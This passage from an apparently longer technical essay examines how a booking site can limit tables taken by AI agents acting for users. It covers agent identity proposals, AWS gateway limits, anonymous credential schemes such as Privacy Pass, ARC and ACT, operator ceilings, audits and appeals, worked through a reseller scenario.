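*OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a partial solution. A company that runs agents usually registers once with OAuth, so all its agents appear as one to other sites. Under the proposal, an attester, a party that vouches for agents, would give each running copy an identifier that lasts as long as the copy does. A subagent would need its own identifier, and its token would show which agent created it, so an agent could not hide its past by creating subagents.

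These identifiers would help a site find and stop a malfunctioning agent, but they are unsuitable for counting people. McGuinness recommends that an instance last only as long as its task or session, and warns against identifiers that follow a user between unrelated activities. A person who starts a new task would therefore often get a new identifier. The attester is also typically the company that runs the agents, so R could vouch for its own agents. If an agent hires a subagent from another company, the proposal leaves the matter to the companies' own arrangements.

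None of this is settled. Flanagan (2026) explains in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that a proposal under discussion in the OAuth group is not yet a standard. Another session at the November meeting dealt with audit records for agents. Kühlewind (2026) had argued in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* that existing logs and authorization systems lack a common way to show, across several companies, who started an action and on whose authority.

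The tokens that exist today support the four counting rules to different degrees.

| Counting rule | What the site has to know | What the tokens provide |
|---|---|---|
| In full to everyone, or equal shares | Every principal, and whether each consented | One user per token, so each principal has to supply one |
| Whoever started the task | Who made the first request | Usually the user who logged in |
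| Whoever controls the agent | Who gives the orders | The agent that sent the request, but not the person directing it |

The last row shows the most serious gap for a site that wants to stop R. If R pays 39 strangers to log in, their tokens identify 39 different users and one acting agent, just as S's tokens do when its agent serves 39 real customers. To tell R from S, the site needs other evidence, such as who pays for the tables and who turns up to eat.

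## Combining units in one rule

If a booking site cannot tell whether 40 tokens represent 40 diners or one reseller, it can limit the harm of guessing wrong by counting each table against both a user limit and an operator limit. A booking must fit under both. The user limit stops one person from taking too many tables, and the operator limit stops an operator from getting unlimited tables by inventing users.

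Suppose each user may hold *c* tables, all of an operator's users together may hold *C*, and user *i* wants *d<sub>i</sub>*. The operator's users can then hold

min(*C*, Σ min(*d<sub>i</sub>*, *c*)).

With a cap of 10 per user and a ceiling of 3,500 for S, all 3,000 of S's customers can each have their one table. A customer who asks for 50 gets 10. If every customer wanted two tables, they would request 6,000 in total and get 3,500, so false aggregation would be 2,500.

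The ceiling is hard to set because S could fill any places above real demand with invented customers. It could fill 500 places this way on a busy Saturday, and 2,500 on a Tuesday when only 1,000 of its customers want a table. The site should therefore adjust the ceiling to demand, for example by basing Tuesday's ceiling on how many of S's diners turned up on recent Tuesdays.

### Amazon's layered limits

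AWS applies several limits at once on its AgentCore gateway, a checkpoint through which a company's users and agents reach tools and AI models. In an example from AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway*, a company allows each user in its basic group 20 requests per minute and the whole group 100. A user who has sent 20 has to wait, even if the group has 80 left. Once five users have sent 20 each, a sixth who has sent none also has to wait. AWS sets its own quotas for the company's whole account, and the lower of the company's limit and AWS's always applies, according to *Add rate limits to a gateway*.

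A cap per user can fail in at least two ways on the gateway. The company can give each user name its own allowance, but AWS warns against counting by a value that changes with each request, because every request would then look like a new user. The cap also fails if an agent logs in under its own name instead of using a token that names the user. The limits per user then no longer apply to the agent, and the company needs a separate limit for it.

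The gateway also "fails open", meaning that it lets a request through if it cannot identify who is asking or if the limiting service is down. AWS advises customers not to rely on these limits for security. Failing open is reasonable for a company that wants to keep its own staff working, but on a booking site, R would leave out the user's name to get around the limit.

AWS can count users because the company's login system identifies each one in a signed token. The booking site has no such system for S's customers, and S may not want to share its customer list.

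### How Privacy Pass counts strangers

Privacy Pass is a protocol that lets a site check that someone has vouched for a visitor without learning who the visitor is. Davidson, Iyengar and Wood (2024), in *The Privacy Pass Architecture*, divide the work among the client (the software that makes the request), an attester that vouches for it, an issuer that signs tokens, and the site. Suppose S is the attester, an independent company is the issuer, and the site allows each customer ten bookings a month. Following the steps in Celi, Davidson and colleagues, in *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocols*, a booking could work like this:

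1. A customer logs in to S. S checks that the customer has received fewer than ten tokens this month and vouches for the customer to the issuer.
2. The client picks a random 32-byte number. It combines the number with a digest of the site's request for a token and an identifier for the issuer's key.
3. The client blinds the result, which means disguising it with a random factor that only the client knows.
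4. The issuer signs the blinded message and sends it back.
5. The client removes the factor. This leaves a valid signature on the original message, and the two together make up the token.
6. The agent sends the token with a booking. The site checks the signature and whether it has seen the number before. If the number is new, the site accepts the booking and records the number, so nobody can use the token again.

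An example with small numbers shows why blinding works. In RSA, a common signature method, the issuer might publish the numbers 33 and 3 and keep 7 secret. All results are remainders after division by 33. The client wants a signature on 5 and picks 2 as its random factor. It computes 5 × 2<sup>3</sup> = 40, which leaves 7, and sends 7 to the issuer. The issuer signs by computing 7<sup>7</sup>, which leaves 28. The client divides by 2 and gets 14. Anyone can check this signature, because 14<sup>3</sup> leaves 5. The issuer saw only 7 and 28, so it cannot recognise 5 or 14 when the client presents them at the booking site. Real keys have about 617 digits, and the real protocol also scrambles the message before signing it.

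Blinding hides the customer from the site and the issuer, but it hides little from S, whose agents make the bookings. It also cannot hide information included in the booking, such as the name a diner gives the restaurant.

Nothing ties a token to the person who received it, so many clients can collect tokens and pass them to one buyer. Davidson and colleagues call this a hoarding attack. For example, R could pay S's customers for the tokens they don't need. Those customers would risk less than people who rent out a personhood credential, because each token is good for only one booking. Davidson and colleagues suggest limiting how fast clients get tokens and comparing where clients receive them with where they spend them. If customers all over the country receive tokens that later arrive from one data centre, someone may be hoarding them, but S's servers would produce the same pattern.

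Cloudflare points out that a site cannot cancel tokens a client already has. The site can refuse a bad request, but the client keeps the rest of its budget. The client also has to fetch a separate signature for every use, which takes about half a kilobyte of traffic, a trivial amount for ten tables but a significant one for an agent that makes thousands of searches.

### ARC and ACT

Two newer schemes replace the stack of tokens with a single credential. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) describes ARC, which lets a client use one credential up to a fixed number of times. For each use, the client computes a tag from its secret, the site's name and a number within the limit. If the client repeats a number at the same site, the tag repeats and the site refuses it. The site cannot connect tags made from different numbers, so an agent can make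 ten bookings at once without revealing that they came from one customer.

ACT, which stands for Anonymous Credit Tokens, uses a hidden counter instead. Schlesinger and Katz (2026), in *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, designed it so that a client can receive credits from an issuer and later spend them there anonymously. Suppose a customer has ten credits and a table costs one:

1. The client reveals a one-time number from its credential, so that it cannot spend the same credential twice.
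2. The client proves that it will have at least zero credits left, without revealing how many. It does this by proving that hidden binary digits add up to the remaining balance. Here the balance is nine, or 8 + 1. No set of binary digits adds up to a negative number, so an overdrawn client cannot produce the proof.
3. The site issues a new credential with a fresh one-time number and one credit fewer, still without seeing the balance.

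The client has to wait for the new credential before it can book again. The wait is a fraction of a second, which hardly matters for a dinner booking but would slow down an agent that sends hundreds of requests at once. In return, the site can stop a client by refusing to issue the next credential. Cloudflare also suggests taking more credits for suspicious requests. In its small demonstration, an agent gets three credits and uses one each time it fetches a pizza menu.

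| | Privacy Pass tokens | ARC | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the client receives | One signature per use | One credential for a fixed number of uses | One credential with a hidden counter |
| Several uses at once | Yes | Yes | No |
| Site can cut off a client's remaining uses | No | No | Yes |
| Data the client sends per use | About 300 bytes | 288 bytes | 1,867 bytes |

ACT suits a stock cap best because the site can give credits back. If the site returns a customer's credit only after the dinner or a cancellation, R cannot sell ten tables in the morning and hold ten more by noon.

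ARC's future is less certain. The IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2026) records that the working group stopped work on ARC on 22 July 2026. The group had not found an attractive version that would keep a client's uses unlinkable if someone later analysed recorded traffic with a quantum computer.

In their current form, ARC and ACT also require whoever checks a credential to have the issuer's secret key. S therefore cannot issue credentials for the booking site unless the two share a key, and S could then create as many as it liked. It is safer for the site to issue the credentials and for S only to vouch for the people who receive them.

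### PACT and Anonymous Bot Authentication

Mozilla proposed such a division in June 2026 under the name PACT (Private Access Control Tokens). Mozilla argues that a site does not need to know who its visitors are as long as each has a limit tied to something scarce, such as a phone number, a paid subscription or an account in good standing. Any company that provides one of these could be an attester. For example, a VPN company could vouch for each of its subscribers.

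Since 2022, Apple has run a narrower system that gives devices a limited supply of Privacy Pass tokens. Mozilla objects that this would make web access depend on expensive hardware from a few manufacturers. Mozilla's browser competes with Apple's, but the concern also applies to Ana, who may not own an approved device.

Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, a July draft, apply similar methods to agents. They build on an architecture that engineers from Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare published the same month, Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026), in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*. The process is as follows:

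1. The client registers with an attester, which checks whatever its policy requires, such as whether the client belongs to a registered company. The attester then signs an endorsement.
2. When the client first visits a site, it proves that it has an endorsement without showing it. The proof includes a code that depends on the endorsement, the site and the current time window.
3. If the site has already seen that code, it refuses, because the client has already used the endorsement there in this window. Otherwise it issues an ACT credential with a usage limit.
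4. The client spends from that credential on later visits.

The site learns which attester vouched for the client and that the endorsement is new in this time window, but not which client it is. It cannot use the credential to link one visit to the next, though an IP address might still identify the client.

Under a stock cap, the time window has to be at least as long as the booking period, and old credentials have to expire when new ones start. Otherwise, if windows last a week and the site takes bookings four weeks ahead, a customer could get ten new credits every week and hold 40 tables. Even with both rules in place, a customer could use two neighbouring windows to hold 20 tables, unless the site subtracts outstanding bookings from the new credits.

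The attester's policy also determines the aggregation unit. If S endorses each customer once, the site counts users. If a company register endorses S, the site counts operators. If an attester endorses every agent that asks, R again has 200 allowances.

Rescorla and Barnes explain that limits per attester do not work on their own, because an attester may have many subscribers, only a few of whom use a particular site. Suppose a phone company vouches for a million people and 30 of them want to book tables on a site. A ceiling of ten million tables, ten for each subscriber, would not restrain any of them. A ceiling of 300 would allow ten for each visitor, but one visitor could take all 300. A limit of ten per client works however many subscribers use the site.

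The draft admits several weaknesses:

- An attester with low standards and cheap registration may give one party many credentials.
- Two clients that use different sites can trade their unused allowances. Someone who never eats out could lend R an allowance for tables in return for something on another site.
- Patterns of misuse are harder to spot, because the site cannot connect one request with the next.
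- The site cannot ban a particular client by name or audit what it has done.

The draft has also had little security analysis. The IETF has set up a mailing list for the underlying architecture, but the list does not belong to a working group.

PACT fits the combined rule less well because it hides which attester vouched for a client. The site learns only that it accepts the attester, so it can't find out, for example, which VPN a visitor pays for. But the site also can't set a ceiling for each attester, and it has to give all newcomers the same starting limit, which Mozilla expects to reflect the weakest attester on the list. Rescorla and Barnes make hiding the attester optional.

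The site could combine the two approaches by using different sources to verify the user and the operator. An outside attester, such as a phone company, would vouch for the customer without identifying them, and S would sign the request with Web Bot Auth. The site could then apply the cap per user and the ceiling per operator without relying on S's count of its customers.

### What keeps an operator honest

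Many operators will probably attest their own customers, because they already have accounts for them. Cloudflare expects concern for their reputation to keep these operators honest, since an issuer can stop trusting an operator that hands out too many tokens.

That threat means little to a company that R formed last week, and it may not deter even S. Suppose S invents 500 customers, takes one table a week for each and sells the tables for $5 each, earning $2,500 a week. If S makes $30 a year from each of its 3,000 real customers, losing them would cost it $90,000 a year. The fraud would earn that much in 36 weeks. Reputation therefore deters S only if someone is likely to discover the fraud fairly soon.

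A small audit makes that likely. If 500 of S's 3,500 claimed customers do not exist, an auditor who contacts 20 at random has a 95% chance of picking at least one invented customer, since 1 − (3,000/3,500)<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.95. On average, the auditor would find about three. One unreachable customer proves little, because honest companies also have dead accounts, but three out of 20 would justify a closer look. S has to finalize the complete list before the auditor chooses from it, because otherwise S could offer 20 real customers. Audits are much less useful against R's hired helpers, because they are real people whom the auditor can reach.

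Sites could also share evidence about attesters without identifying users. Mozilla suggests that each client send an encrypted record of which attester it used, split among several servers. The servers could add up the records to learn how much abuse came through each attester, but none could read an individual record. The section on feedback about attesters in Schlesinger and colleagues is still a placeholder.

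A site that catches an operator cheating needs a penalty it is willing to use. Refusing all of S's endorsements would turn away 3,000 diners, so S might expect the site to back down. The problem is worse when an issuer hides its attesters. Davidson and colleagues note that the site then cannot tell good tokens from bad ones, so one compromised attester makes all of that issuer's tokens untrustworthy. A ceiling per operator lets the site respond in proportion. It could cut S's ceiling from 3,500 to the 3,000 customers it has confirmed, then raise it again after a clean audit.

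### When separate accounts count as one

The ceiling does little if R can register a new operator whenever it reaches the limit. The site therefore needs to say in advance which connections lead it to treat separate accounts as one. Drawing on the futures cases, it could choose connections that show who gives the orders or who profits:

- the same person owns at least 25% of both operators, the level at which many ownership registers start;
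- the same person directs both operators' bookings;
- one party pays for both accounts' tables or receives the money from reselling them;
- tables regularly pass from one account to the other before the dinner.

Using the same model, cloud company or internet address should not be on the list, because strangers often do. Similar bookings are also weak evidence, since many people want a table at eight on a Saturday.

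Even a good sign will flag many honest operators if evaders are rare. Suppose a site has 1,000 operators, of which 10 are R's hidden companies. A sign that appears in 90% of hidden companies and only 2% of honest operators would flag 9 of R's companies and about 20 honest operators. More than two thirds of the flagged operators would be honest. The site should therefore treat such a sign as creating a presumption that the operator can rebut.

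The burden of proof can depend on the strength of the connection. Once the site has shown one of the listed connections, the operator should have to prove independence, because the operator has the contracts and bank records. If the site only suspects a connection from similar behaviour, it should have to find more evidence before merging allowances.

Operators with a common owner may still be independent, and the CFTC accepts this for futures traders. The site could let them file a short notice stating that they choose their bookings independently, keep their money separate and do not exchange tables.

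Futures traders can rely on an exemption immediately because the CFTC can fine them later. A booking site has less time, because if every notice took effect at once, R could file a false one, fill the new ceiling and sell the tables before anyone read it. It makes sense to let notices take effect immediately for operators with a clean record or a deposit, and to make others wait for a check. If a notice turns out to be false, the site can merge the ceilings, cancel any tables above the limit and keep the deposit.

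### Agents without credentials

Some honest users will have no attester. Davidson and colleagues warn that sites could shut them out of services that used to be open to everyone. They suggest accepting many kinds of attestation, including CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from machines), but note that a token then gives only as much assurance as the easiest check accepted. Mozilla also keeps CAPTCHAs as a fallback for people without endorsements, although it reports that bots now solve them faster and more reliably than people.

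A booking site can instead set aside a fixed share of its tables for all agents without credentials combined, with a low limit for each agent. Requests that the site cannot attribute to anyone would also count toward that share, whereas AWS's gateway would let them through.

This protects the rest of the tables but not the other people who share the allowance. R's software is faster than most, so it may use up the allowance before Ana tries to book. A lottery would not help much, since R could enter a thousand agents against Ana's one. Her best option is an endorsement from a company that already knows her, such as her phone or VPN provider.

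### Appeals

To object, customers need to know which limit stopped them. AWS's gateway includes the name of the limit in its refusal, and a booking site could do the same. A diner who has reached the personal cap can cancel a table. If S's ceiling blocks a diner who has booked no tables, the diner can complain to S or the site, and S can ask for a higher ceiling.

Anonymous credentials make appeals harder. If a customer's hidden counter is lower than it should be, the site cannot look up why, because it never knew which bookings were the customer's. The customer would have to reveal those bookings or ask for S's records. But S may be at fault, for instance if it gave the customer's endorsement to someone else. The site should therefore accept appeals directly from customers, even if they must give up some privacy to appeal.

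An appeal about Friday's dinner is useless if the answer comes on Monday. The site could offer one provisional table while it decides each appeal, but R would then file 2,000 appeals. To limit the damage, the site could take provisional tables from a small fixed reserve and allow one per endorsed customer. Operators that the site has merged with others could instead keep the tables they already hold for their customers during the appeal, but not add new ones above the joint ceiling.

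Someone who did not make the original decision should hear the appeal. The site should also publish how often it reverses its decisions, since frequent reversals would suggest that its list of connections is too broad.

### Signs that the rule is failing

Crowding just below a limit is a common sign of evasion. If most diners hold one or two tables but hundreds of one operator's customers hold exactly ten, those customers may be fronts for one reseller. In its advice on shared agent services, AWS recommends alarms for customers who approach their limits. A booking site should also look for groups of customers who stay close to the limit. Honest customers can crowd below a cap that is too low, but their demand usually varies from one person to the next.

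With anonymous credentials, the site cannot see how many tables each customer holds, but it can still compare totals if it knows the attester. For example, S might average one table per credential, with 3,000 tables for 3,000 newly issued credentials, while one of R's companies averages ten, with 500 tables for 50 credentials.

A sudden rise in new users or operators can mean that splitting has become profitable. The site should check whether the rise follows a cut in the cap or an increase in resale prices, and whether the new customers turn up for dinner. A successful advertising campaign also brings many customers at once, but they are unlikely to all book the maximum.

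Complaints from one operator's customers usually point to the opposite error. If the site refuses many people who hold no tables because their operator has reached its ceiling, the ceiling is too low for the number of strangers sharing it. The site can measure this by the share of refusals caused by the operator's ceiling alone. But S could produce the same complaints by filling its ceiling with invented customers, so the site should audit S before raising the ceiling.

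### The booking site under the combined rule

Suppose the site adopts these limits:

- Each user may hold 10 tables.
- S, whose customer list has passed an audit, has a ceiling of 3,500.
- A new operator has a ceiling of 50, which it shares with any other operators under the same owner.
- Agents without credentials share 100 tables, with at most two per agent.

If everyone attests honestly, R's five companies report that they all act for one user, R's owner, who gets 10 tables. S's 3,000 customers get one table each. Ana has no attester, so she takes her two tables from the shared allowance.

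Suppose one of R's companies invents 500 customers. The cap per user alone would allow those customers 5,000 tables, so R could have all 2,000 it wants. But the ceiling limits the company to 50 tables, worth $250. If R also hides its ownership behind nominees and all five companies invent customers, they can hold 250 tables, worth $1,250.

S could do more damage because the site trusts it more. Suppose S invents 500 customers and sells their tables to R. If S's real customers book first, they get their 3,000 tables and R gets the remaining 500, plus its owner's 10. If the invented customers book first and take more than one table each, R can get all 2,000. That leaves 1,510 tables under S's ceiling, so 1,490 real customers go without.

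| What happens | R | S's customers | Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone attests honestly | 10 | 3,000 | 2 |
| One of R's companies invents 500 customers, and the site has no operator ceilings | 2,000 | 3,000 | 2 |
| The same company invents 500 customers under the combined rule | 50 | 3,000 | 2 |
| All five of R's companies invent customers and hide their owner | 250 | 3,000 | 2 |
| S invents 500 customers for R, and its real customers book first | 510 | 3,000 | 2 |
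| S invents 500 customers for R, and they book first | 2,000 | 1,510 | 2 |
| R attests honestly but also uses 50 agents without credentials | 110 | 3,000 | 0 |

S would have trouble hiding the case in which 1,490 of its customers go without, because many of them would complain. The version in which R gets 510 tables is harder to notice. Finding it would probably take an audit, and preventing it would probably take a lower ceiling.

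The ceiling of 50 for new operators has a drawback, because it makes each hidden company worth more to R. Under a flat cap of ten per operator, a hidden company was worth $50. It is now worth $250, since R can fill it with invented customers. R would need 40 hidden companies to hold all 2,000 tables, 35 more than it has. At Kentucky's $40 registration fee, those 35 would cost $1,400 and bring in tables worth $8,750.

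The site could ask new operators for a deposit. If it audits one new operator in four before the tables can change hands, R has a 75% chance of gaining $250 and a 25% chance of losing the deposit, so the deposit has to be more than $750 for R to expect a loss. To spare small honest companies, the site could waive the deposit for new operators whose customers have endorsements from an outside attester. To qualify for the waiver, R would have to find a real person for every ten tables.
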